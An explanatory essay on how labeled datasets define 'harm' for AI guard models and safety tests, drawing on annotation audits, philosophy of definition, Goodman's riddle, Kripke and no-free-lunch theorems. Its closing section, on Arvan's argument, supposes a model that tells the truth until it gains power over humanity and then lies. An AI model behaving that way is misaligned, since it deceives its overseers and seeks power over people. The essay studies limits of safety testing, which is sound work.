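# Labeled Examples as a Definition of Harm

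## Defining a concept by listing cases

Many AI systems learn what counts as harmful from a labeled set, a finite list of cases that people have marked as harmful or harmless. The cases may be questions to a chatbot, a chatbot's answers, or images. Developers use these sets to train safety filters and to score finished systems, often without writing down any other definition of harm. Some researchers have offered guarantees, even formal proofs, about systems that learned from the labels. How much those guarantees cover depends on what a list of examples defines, a question philosophers studied long before chatbots existed.

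### Lists and conditions

The extension of a term is everything the term applies to. The extension of "dog" contains every past, present and future dog, including those no one will ever point at. *Definition*, Hitchcock's guide to writing and judging definitions, contrasts a term's extension with its intension, the way the term picks those things out.

An extensional definition lists the cases a term covers, while an intensional definition states the condition a case must meet. For example, "weekend day" can be defined extensionally as Saturday or Sunday, or intensionally as a day of the week on which most offices close. In much of the world these two definitions cover the same days. If the working week changed, the list would still contain Saturday and Sunday, but the condition would cover whichever days offices now closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls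 a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. A definition can fit every case examined so far and still fail both standards, because an actual case that no one has examined may be a counterexample.

A complete list of cases fixes exactly which things a concept covers, but making one is harder than it looks. Hitchcock gives the example of defining "corvid" as a crow, raven, jackdaw, jay or magpie. The family has 120 species, so the definition is wrong, and the best way to fix it without describing what corvids have in common is to present the names as examples. Sometimes a partial list is enough because everyone continues it in the same way, as with "the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, and so on".

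A list of harmful cases has no such obvious continuation, and no one could write it in full. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still far more than any team could read. The wording alone also doesn't always determine whether a string is harmful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, notes that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. The same sentence about a drug dose may be fine for one patient and dangerous for another. For practical purposes the possible cases are unlimited, so a labeled set is always partial.

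An alternative to listing cases is to write down the condition that makes something harmful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice and finds it very hard to formalize, because doing so would take a detailed model of the world in which the advice has its effects. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would avoid this, but someone would then have to extract the system's beliefs, and no one can do that reliably for a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague, and in edge cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed at all.

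Non-moral concepts can also be hard to define. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks how to specify what a pedestrian is, and cites evidence that rules can capture such categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. People can often recognize a case when they see one. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from several hundred human judgments. For each judgment, a person watched two videos and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. None of the judges had to write an equation for a backflip. Designers who collect labels for harm rely on the same ability, although annotators agree less readily about harm than about backflips.

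### Three readings of a labeled set

Suppose the designers of a chatbot label four requests. They label requests for help picking the lock on a neighbor's door and disabling a shop's burglar alarm as harmful, and requests for help fitting a new lock and advice on choosing an alarm as harmless. A user who has lost her key then asks how to pick the lock on her own front door. How her request should be classified depends on how the designers interpret their list.

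The designers might mean that harm is exactly what the list contains. Some lists do work this way. For example, a day missing from a country's list of public holidays is not a public holiday. On this *exhaustive reading*, the lost-key request is harmless by definition, but so is a request for a nerve agent recipe, since neither is on the list. The reading also makes it pointless to label examples as harmless, because everything unlisted would already be harmless. The fact that designers collect harmless examples suggests they mean something else.

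On the *evidential reading*, people already have a concept of harm, and each label records what that concept implies about one case. The lost-key request has a right answer before anyone labels it, and the four labels are evidence of that answer but may be too few to identify it. A label can also be mistaken. According to Hitchcock, a definition that reports existing usage is a hypothesis about what people have meant. He gives the case of a child who learns "fish" from pointing and then calls a whale a fish. Every example the child saw may have been correct, but the child is still wrong about the whale because the word already had a meaning that the examples did not fully convey.

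Engineers naturally treat labeled examples as evidence of a concept rather than as its definition, as a failure recounted by Rudner and Toner shows. Amazon built a tool to rate résumés and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with wording such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project could regard this as a fault only because they took the hiring record as evidence of who was a strong candidate. If the record had defined a strong candidate, there would have been nothing to correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows for a difference between the labels and the concept when it suggests defining harm through something no one observes directly, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, as well as through labels.

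Reading the labels as evidence of what counts as harm gives a system a reason to be cautious about unlisted cases. Rudner and Toner describe inverse reward design, in which a system treats the objective its designers wrote down as one piece of evidence about what is good. Systems built this way take fewer risks and seek correction more often. A chatbot that treated its four labels the same way might ask a person about the lost-key request before answering.

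The remaining possibility is that the designers are still deciding what "harmful" will mean in their system. On this *stipulative reading*, the four verdicts can be unwise but not false. The lost-key request has no answer until some rule supplies one, and choosing that rule is part of defining "harmful".

The FBI's handbook for crime statistics, which Hitchcock discusses at length, defines murder partly by listing cases. Some 17,000 law enforcement agencies report to the FBI under many different criminal codes, and the totals mean little unless the agencies classify deaths the same way. Under the handbook, a death from injuries received in a fight generally counts as murder or non-negligent manslaughter. The handbook also lists ten scenarios that agencies must count (in one, a man in a fight goes through a second-floor window and dies) and four that they must not. If an incident is unlike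 any of the fourteen, an agency can apply the handbook's written condition, the willful killing of one human being by another. A labeled set for harm often has no such condition. Training will still produce some verdict on the lost-key request, even if nobody chose the rule behind it.

Designers may well want to mix reports of existing usage with stipulations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for a definition that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry puts it, respects some central uses of a term and is stipulative on others. A designer could treat the two burglary labels as reports of what everyone means by harm, and a label on some borderline request as a decision. This works as long as someone records which labels are reports, because only those can be mistaken.

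### Notation

A few symbols make these differences easier to handle. Write x for a case and X for the collection of all possible cases. A label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The labeled set is

D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)},

with n = 4 in the chatbot example. A concept is a rule c that assigns 1 or 0 to every case in X, listed or not, and its extension is the collection of cases for which c(x) = 1. A concept is consistent with D if c(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

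Consistency by itself places no limit on what c does with unlisted cases. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the role of data in machine learning, states the consequence: without assumptions, there is no basis for predictions about cases no one has seen. One way to make an assumption explicit is to fix a hypothesis class H, the collection of concepts that the designer considers possible before seeing any label. The version space V contains the concepts in H that survive the labels:

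V = {c ∈ H : c(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n}.

Let H contain just three concepts. Under c₁, a request is harmful if it seeks help getting past a lock or an alarm; under c₂, if it seeks help entering a place without the owner's consent; and under c₃, if it concerns a burglar alarm. The labels rule out c₃, which misclassifies the requests about the neighbor's lock and choosing an alarm. Both c₁ and c₂ match all four labels, so V = {c₁, c₂}. The request about the lost key is harmful under c₁ but harmless under c₂, while a request for a bread recipe is harmless under both. The region of agreement is the set of cases that every concept in V classifies the same way, so here it includes the bread recipe but not the lost key. With a realistic hypothesis class, V contains vastly more than two concepts.

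Under the exhaustive reading, the concept assigns 1 to the cases marked 1 in D and 0 to everything else. Under the evidential reading, people already have a concept c*, and yᵢ = c*(xᵢ) wherever the annotator made no mistake. The stipulative reading requires a rule for choosing one member of V, and nothing in D favors one member over another.

The last symbol is P, a distribution, which gives the probabilities with which different cases turn up. Two sources can supply the same kind of case with very different probabilities. *Datasets* recounts how the US standards agency NIST once collected handwritten digits for training from Census Bureau employees and digits for testing from high school students. A difference of this sort between the distribution behind the labeled cases and the one a system meets in use is a distribution shift. (The researchers who turned the NIST digits into the well-known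 MNIST collection removed the difference by mixing the two sources and splitting them again.)

### What labeled sets do in AI systems

A labeled set can serve as training data, a test set, or a specification, and sometimes as more than one of these.

Labeled examples are most familiar as training data. A guard model is a classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. According to *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), developers typically leave the understanding of safety rules to external guardrails like these, which they train to judge whether an output complies. To train a guard model on labels, a developer adjusts its parameters until its classifications match as many labels in D as possible. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on another model's internal activations, the numbers the model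 computes while processing a text. Either could be trained on the four lock-and-alarm labels, though four would be far too few.

In both cases the developer optimizes a stand-in. Rudner and Toner note that image classifiers learn by making the fewest errors on a given set of labeled images, whereas the designer wants a classifier that gets any image right. They call what the designer wants the ideal specification, the stand-in the design specification, and the system's observed behavior in use the revealed specification. On the evidential reading, c* belongs to the ideal specification and D to the design specification.

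To test a system, a developer holds back some labeled cases from training and counts how often the system's verdicts match the labels. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A guard model that matches the labels on 970 of 1,000 held-back requests scores 97 percent. *Datasets* warns against treating such a score as a general fact about the system, because accuracy depends heavily on the distribution of the test cases. A test set also can't distinguish two concepts unless it contains a case on which they differ. A guard model that had learned c₁ and one that had learned c₂ would get identical scores on any test without a lost-key request or something like it.

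It is more contentious to use a labeled set as a specification, which is a statement of required behavior precise enough to check a system against. Engineers who certify aircraft and similar machines normally write requirements first and then verify the product against them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) allows that when a component learns from labeled examples, the data could count as detailed requirements for its behavior. On this view, the supplier of a runway detector might deliver labeled pictures of runways instead of the pages of text that would have come with an older component.

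*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* rejects substituting a training set for a specification. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have specified a component's safety requirements completely, and a training set does not do that. Training does not verify the model either, because a model fitted to D will agree with D, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so the agreement is not an independent check. The objection is hard to answer because D is a complete specification only on the exhaustive reading, and on that reading it is useless for harm. The white paper's claim holds only in a weaker form, in which the examples are some of the requirements and something else must supply the rest.

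*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one candidate for that something else. The designer writes the top level of the specification in formal logic, for example "the system never gives a harmful answer", and uses a neural network trained on data in place of the word "harmful". This is level 4 on the paper's scale of safety specifications, which runs from 0 (none) to 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts). It gives a prover something definite to work with, but a proof would establish only that the chatbot never gives an answer the network classes as harmful. The network may or may not class instructions for the woman locked out of her own house as harmful, depending on whether it learned c₁, c₂ or some other concept that fits the labels.

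## What the labels record

Unlike the four lock-and-alarm labels, real labels come with a history. A developer picks the cases, writes instructions (or decides not to), collects votes from annotators and merges them, and the final 1 or 0 depends on all of these steps.

### Who chooses the cases

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe how they built a large safety dataset of the same name. They took questions that other researchers had designed to provoke chatbots into harmful answers and had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answer each one several times. More than 70 crowdworkers then judged the question-and-answer pairs. About 55 percent of the labels were "unsafe". That figure reflects how provocative the questions were and how readily Alpaca complied, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful answers in ordinary use.

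Language models wrote most of the cases in WildGuardMix, the dataset from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). Of its 86,759 training items, only 1,888 are prompts from real users' conversations with chatbots. Some of the synthetic prompts look harmful but are harmless, like "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running computer program. Their harmless labels rule out crude concepts, as the harmless label on choosing an alarm did. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that a model won't treat the word "make" as a danger sign.

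The mix of cases affects the trained model even if every label is right. When the Qwen team doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from one to one, the model classified some borderline cases as safe instead of unsafe.

The labels don't always come from people. GPT-4 checked the labels on most of WildGuardMix's synthetic training responses, and OpenAI's moderation service labeled the prompts from real users. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human annotators on 500 items. The two agreed on whether the prompt was harmful for 92 percent of items, but on whether the response was harmful for only 82 percent. A training label of this kind records GPT-4's judgment, which usually matches that of a human panel.

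### What annotators are told

Following fairly detailed instructions, the BeaverTails annotators judged each question together with its answer, so a dangerous question followed by an answer that defuses it counts as safe. They checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and labeled it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them.

The instructions settle some hard cases by example. In one, a user asks what happened on January 6th and the chatbot describes a Ukrainian presidential election. The answer is false, but annotators were told to mark it safe because it doesn't bear on safety, law or morality. They were told to mark an answer unsafe if it said that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine. An annotator who thought the January 6th answer harmful would still have to mark it safe. The label therefore records what the annotator took the instructions to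 imply, and some of those instructions stipulate what "harmful" means.

Annotators can also misunderstand the task. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and a user who was trying to provoke it. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's last response. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, later used the ratings to infer what each person had reacted to. They listed features of each conversation, such as "model changes the subject", fitted short rules to each rater's labels, and compared these with rules fitted to labels from safety experts. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. The fitted rules are only approximations (rules fitted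 the same way reproduced 71 to 91 percent of labels on two other datasets), but this pattern suggests that these raters probably misunderstood what they were supposed to judge rather than held different values.

### The audit of Anthropic's dataset

Anthropic gave crowdworkers no definition of harm for its 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset because it wanted more varied material. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), by which time developers had used it to train more than 200 models. For the harmlessness portion, crowdworkers did red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output. They then picked the more harmful response from each pair they were shown.

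The auditors sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten topic clusters: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and "irrelevant". The irrelevant prompts weren't harmful. One crowdworker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Other crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, but nothing in the dataset marks the difference in severity.

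The auditors also read about 4,200 conversations that ended with the response crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They judged only 11.8 percent of these responses acceptable, meaning the model refused to engage or explained why the request was a problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

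These percentages reflect the auditors' own judgment, and they labeled each conversation only once, so we can't tell how much a second reader would have agreed. The 44.5 percent is also less serious than it looks, because a string of punctuation marks is harmless. The 43.7 percent is more serious, because a crowdworker's preference means only that one response is less harmful than another, and both may be harmful. A developer who treats the preferred response as an example of harmless behavior is assuming something the crowdworkers didn't claim.

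The choice of cases also made words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" more common in the harmlessness portion than in the helpfulness portion. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an older language model, on the helpfulness portion alone, it refused 0.1 percent of safe test prompts. When trained on the whole dataset, it refused 33.7 percent. Removing every sample whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms lowered the rate to 23.2 percent, which suggests that the model had learned to connect those terms with harm. The evidence is mixed, though, because the same filtering slightly raised the refusal rate of a second model, and the software counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", which a confused model also produces.

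### Which harms are on the list

Developers write different categories, so written categories don't guarantee a common definition of harm. Qwen3Guard has eight categories for a chatbot's outputs, plus one for user prompts that try to override the model's instructions. Its category for politically sensitive topics covers false information about governments, historical events and public figures. The BeaverTails category for politics covers strong subjective opinions, and the instructions to annotators describe a safe answer as one that stays neutral.

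Suppose a user asks about a president's tax plan and the chatbot replies, "It's a terrible plan and Congress should reject it." This reply is unsafe under the BeaverTails instructions, but Qwen3Guard's categories don't cover it, since it contains no false claim and insults no one. BeaverTails counts the January 6th answer as safe, but the answer is false information about a historical event, so Qwen3Guard's category could apply if a chatbot's mistake can count as "deliberate".

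*SingGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard model, gives animal abuse and agent safety their own top-level categories. Qwen3Guard has neither, although its catch-all category of unethical acts probably covers cruelty to animals. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, notes that many organizations still use custom definitions that differ from the standard list of hazards published by the industry group MLCommons. Definitions can also change within a product line. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard started with six categories and later adopted MLCommons' thirteen.

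Developers also draw the line at different levels of severity. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen team scored both modes with F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the Aegis test set, the mid-sized model scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, the same model scored 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, so no single setting would have matched both sets of labels.

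A "harmless" label is ambiguous without the list of harm categories that annotators were given. It may mean that annotators looked for a certain kind of harm and found none, or that nobody asked them to look for it. A developer who pools several datasets mixes labels with these two meanings.

### Merging the votes

Most datasets reduce several votes to one label by majority. Suppose all five annotators mark the request for help picking a neighbor's lock as harmful, but only three of them mark the request from the woman who has lost her own key as harmful. Majority vote gives y = 1 in both cases. A guard model trained on the merged labels gets no sign that the second case was close, and a test based on them penalizes a model equally for failing to flag either request.

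The 3–2 label is also much less stable. Imagine that 60 percent of all possible annotators would call the lost-key request harmful. The probability that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators do so is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Roughly one panel in three would have recorded the opposite label, so the label depends largely on which five people were on the panel. If 95 percent of annotators would call the neighbor's-lock request harmful, the same calculation gives a probability of more than 0.99 that a panel would label it harmful.

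The order in which answers are merged can also change the label. DICES raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as finding it unsafe. Suppose one rater objects only to bias, a second only to misinformation and a third only to a political endorsement, while two raters object to nothing. Three of the five find the conversation unsafe, so the majority label is unsafe. But if the votes on each question are merged first, each objection is outvoted four to one and the conversation is labeled safe. Neither order is a mistake, since the first records that most raters objected to something and the second records that no single objection had a majority.

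Some votes and cases never reach the final dataset. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Rao and colleagues removed items from the WildGuardMix test set when no two of three annotators agreed, meaning one answered harmful, one harmless and one unsure. The boundary of harm is least clear in these cases, and a guard model's test score doesn't reflect them.

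Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label comes from disagreement between classifiers, not from split human votes. The Qwen team trained some classifiers to be strict and others to be lenient by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples, and marked a case controversial when their predictions conflicted. The label therefore shows how much a classifier's verdict depends on its training mix, but not whether people would disagree about the same cases.

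### How much annotators agree

Raw agreement can be misleading because two annotators who label at random will still sometimes agree. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement expected by chance. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) calculated alpha for the 104 DICES raters who remained after the 19 were dropped.

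| Dataset | Annotators per case | Measure | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.34 on average | Raw agreement | 81.68% on safe or unsafe | Ji and colleagues |
| WildGuardMix test set | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 on prompt harm, 0.50 on response harm, 0.72 on refusal | Rao and colleagues |
| DICES (350 conversations) | 104 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 to 0.22 within racial and ethnic groups | Prabhakaran and colleagues |

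Chance accounts for part of the BeaverTails agreement figure, which looks the best. With about 55 percent of labels unsafe, two annotators labeling at random in that proportion would agree roughly 51 percent of the time. If 81.68 percent is the rate at which pairs of annotators agreed, the figure corrected for chance is (0.82 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.63. In WildGuardMix, annotators agreed much more on whether a chatbot had refused than on whether anything was harmful, as one would expect if harm is the harder concept to apply.

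Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that the DICES figures are low because alpha overcorrects for the uneven split between safe and unsafe ratings, and they found much higher agreement with other measures. The conversations were also adversarial, so hard cases were probably common.

Language models used in place of human labelers also disagree. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of the responses.

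### Noise or several concepts of harm

On one view, disagreement is noise that arises when annotators miss the correct label c*(x) through haste, confusion or a slip. Majority vote is then a sensible remedy. If each of five annotators is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. The merged label is an estimate of c*(x), and a 3–2 split gives a weaker estimate than a 5–0 split.

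Some of the evidence fits this view well. The rushed DICES raters and those who judged the user instead of the chatbot were making mistakes. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabeled WildGuardMix prompts on a four-point scale of harm, and when two of them disagreed, they were usually only one step apart. A model trained on the combined human labels also did better than one trained on the original labels, with everything else held fixed. Combining the labels evidently recovered something useful, although annotators one step apart might also be applying the same idea of harm with different thresholds.

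On the other view, annotators disagree because they have different concepts of harm. Annotator k applies a concept cₖ and may apply it perfectly. The merged label records that most of the panel's concepts cover the case, and the two people outvoted on the lost-key request haven't made an error. Using the majority's verdict means choosing whose concept the system will follow. Oesterling and colleagues object that this choice can silence minority perspectives, and they found DICES conversations that particular demographic groups called unsafe but the overall majority called safe.

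Evidence that such differences follow demographic lines is uneven. Prabhakaran and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 suggests that the group shares a perspective. White men in DICES scored 1.26, largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by almost three to one. But age and gender on their own showed no significant effect, and few of the DICES results remained significant after a correction for running many tests. The pattern was stronger in a second dataset, in which more than 4,000 people from eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media comments. Raters from several regions had distinct perspectives even after the correction.

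Independent noise can't explain all the disagreement in DICES, however. With more than 100 raters, random errors should nearly cancel out. Even if each rater were right only 60 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. Yet the majority label differed from the safety experts' label on 34 percent of conversations. Only the experts said unsafe in 30 percent of conversations, and only the crowd did in 4 percent. Either most raters missed the same problems or the experts were applying a stricter concept of safety, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

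Other disagreements fit neither view neatly. In some DICES conversations, the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called this safe, but some raters called it unsafe. The instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough, so both answers were consistent with them. A written policy could specify this, but whoever wrote it would be choosing between the two concepts.

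Aroyo and colleagues concede that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error. They released every individual rating along with the combined labels, so other researchers can try to separate the two. A developer who has only the combined labels can't do this. If a guard model's output doesn't match a 3–2 label, the mismatch will count as an error in any guarantee about the model's error rate, whether the raters split because of sincere disagreement or rater error.

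## Why many concepts fit the same labels

Even if annotators agreed about every case and never made a mistake, their labels would still fit many different concepts of harm.

### Counting the concepts

Suppose there are N possible cases and annotators have labeled n of them. A concept consistent with these labels can assign either 1 or 0 to each of the remaining N − n cases. Each unlabeled case doubles the number of such concepts, so there are 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ of them.

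For example, an act could be described by three yes-or-no features, in this order: injury is likely, someone affected has not consented, and the person acts deliberately. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, 110 describes an accidental act that is likely to injure someone who did not consent. Three features give eight possible cases, and annotators have labeled four of them.

| Case | Example | Label |
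|---|---|---|
| 000 | A dancer accidentally brushes against her partner | none |
| 001 | A barber cuts a customer's hair | harmless |
| 010 | A commuter picks up a stranger's umbrella by mistake | harmless |
| 011 | A man secretly reads his roommate's diary | none |
| 100 | Two rugby players accidentally clash heads in a match | harmless |
| 101 | A boxer punches his opponent in a match | none |
| 110 | A builder accidentally drops a brick onto a crowded sidewalk | harmful |
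| 111 | A mugger hits a stranger with a bottle | none |

Before any case is labeled, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Each label halves the number, so four labels leave 16. One of the 16 is "injury likely and no consent", which covers the brick and the mugger. Another is "at least two of the three features", which also covers the boxer and the diary. A third, "exactly two of the three features", covers the brick, the boxer and the diary but not the mugger. A fourth covers only the brick, and the exhaustive reading would give this one.

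For each unlabeled case, eight of the 16 concepts classify it as harmful and eight as harmless. If the hypothesis class contains every concept, the region of agreement is therefore only the four labeled cases. The mugger's case is as undecided as the boxer's, although hardly anyone would hesitate to call the mugger's act harmful. People use what they already know about harm, which is not in the four labels, to reject the concepts that classify his act as harmless. To narrow the 16 concepts without more labels, a designer has to assume something about harm in advance.

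Larger datasets still leave a vast number of concepts that fit the labels. A 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word strings, so there are 2^(10⁶⁰) ways to divide them into harmful and harmless. Even if all 86,759 training items in WildGuardMix were among those strings, 2^(10⁶⁰ − 86,759) of these divisions would fit their labels.

Most of these concepts are absurd, but the labels in a real dataset can also fit a plausible concept other than harm. For *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) assembled 2,583 pairs of texts to test methods for removing harmful knowledge from language models. Each pair shows a harmful and a benign use of the same idea, such as encryption or automation. GPT-3.5 wrote all the harmful texts, and GPT-5 wrote all the benign ones. The researchers had GPT-5 copy the structure and approximate length of each harmful text, but they warn that remaining differences in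 style may act as shortcuts for telling the two groups apart.

"Harmful" and "written by GPT-3.5" both fit all 5,166 labels. Adding more pairs made the same way would never separate the two concepts, but a single harmful text by GPT-5 or harmless text by GPT-3.5 would. Kale and Harris also note that their benign texts lean toward defensive and educational uses, so "not educational" may nearly fit the labels too. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model would pick up the style or the harm.

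### Goodman's riddle

It is difficult to reduce the count by throwing out contrived concepts and keeping natural ones, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue.

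Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the words one starts with. "Grue" seems contrived because defining it in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning a time. "Bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

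The eight cases have the same symmetry. Call an act "mixed" if exactly one of the features "no consent" and "deliberate" applies to it. The rule "injury likely and mixed" fits all four labels and is as short as "injury likely and no consent", but it classifies the boxer's punch as harmful and the mugger's attack as harmless. Although "mixed" is defined here from two simpler features, someone who started with "mixed" and "deliberate" would have to define "no consent" the same way, as the feature that applies when exactly one of them does.

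Many concepts fit the same labels, and Goodman's riddle shows that preferring the simplest one doesn't settle which one is meant, because what counts as simple depends on a vocabulary that the labels don't supply. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, treat the riddle as a problem of description. Even if we knew that extending past patterns into the future was justified, we would still have to say which patterns to extend.

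Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have relied on it in far more predictions. This gives some reason to prefer "no consent" to "mixed". It doesn't help us choose between "injury likely and no consent" and "at least two of the three features", since both rules use familiar words.

### Kripke on following a rule

In both the count and Goodman's riddle, annotators can mean something definite by "harmful", and the learner's problem is to find out what. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke questioned whether people mean anything definite by their words, using an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

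Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that matches what she meant is 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions.

The skeptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. She might recall telling herself to count two heaps together, but the skeptic can raise the same doubt about "count". She might point out that she is disposed to answer 125. But she is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition about them. A disposition also determines only what she would answer, which may differ from what she should answer. Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that there is no such fact. Other people accept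 that she means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs.

The evidential reading of a labeled set assumes a correct label c*(x) for every case, including kinds of case that no annotator has ever thought about. If the skeptic in Kripke's account is right, nothing about the annotators' past labels or intentions determines those labels, which undermines this reading. Writing down a definition of harm wouldn't determine them either, because people would have to interpret its words too.

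Agreement with other people is a good standard for addition, where nearly everyone gives the same answer, but a weaker one for harm, because annotators often disagree about which responses are harmful.

Kripke's argument applies to every word, so it gives no special reason to distrust labels for harm, and many philosophers reject it. It is easier to accept the weaker conclusion that when annotators disagree about a kind of case that is new to them, there may be no existing right answer for a model to learn.

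### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, limit how much a cleverer learning algorithm can help find the right concept among all those that fit the labels.

Given the four labels above, an algorithm that turns a labeled set into a concept returns a verdict on each of the four unlabeled cases. The true concept could be any of the 16. The algorithm gets all four verdicts right for one of the 16, three right for four of them, two for six, one for four, and none for one, which averages to two of the four. This is true of every such algorithm, even one designed to extend the labels perversely. In general, if every way of labeling the unseen cases counts equally, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on them.

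Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This would apply even to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-back data, so an "anti-cross-validation" that chose the worst method would be just as justified. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly argues that if two scientists choose differently from the same set of favorite algorithms, the theorems give no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

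Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all the concepts equally, because this amounts to assuming that each unlabeled case has a fifty-fifty chance of being harmful, even when seven of the eight cases are labeled. Under that assumption, no algorithm can learn about unlabeled cases from labeled ones, so all algorithms do equally badly. Wolpert held that anyone who uses a particular algorithm must show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must first justify his uniform average, and that he hasn't done so.

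A weaker theorem holds without the average. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, if the sample is no larger than half the number of possible cases, every algorithm has an expected error above 1/4 in some situation where another algorithm would make no errors. Any such algorithm must therefore be biased toward some concepts over others.

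Many standard algorithms take a hypothesis class as input as well as data. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the concept in the class that makes the fewest errors on the labels. Learning theory can justify this method relative to whatever class the designer supplies, and can show that it is better than picking the concept with the most errors. But neither this justification nor the labels alone can establish whether the class contains anything close to the right concept of harm.

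### Arvan's argument against safety testing

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that finite testing can never establish that an AI system is aligned, meaning that human values guide its behavior. His reason is that a language model can face an effectively unlimited number of prompts and situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny fraction of them. He compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie.

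Everything researchers could observe before that date fits both functions. Arvan claims that infinitely many misaligned functions fit any set of safety tests, so researchers can't know which function a model has learned until it misbehaves. He thinks studying a model's internal workings doesn't help, because that also produces a limited set of observations. His second function is much like "grue", with lying in place of blue. The date has now passed, which rules out that function but not those with later dates.

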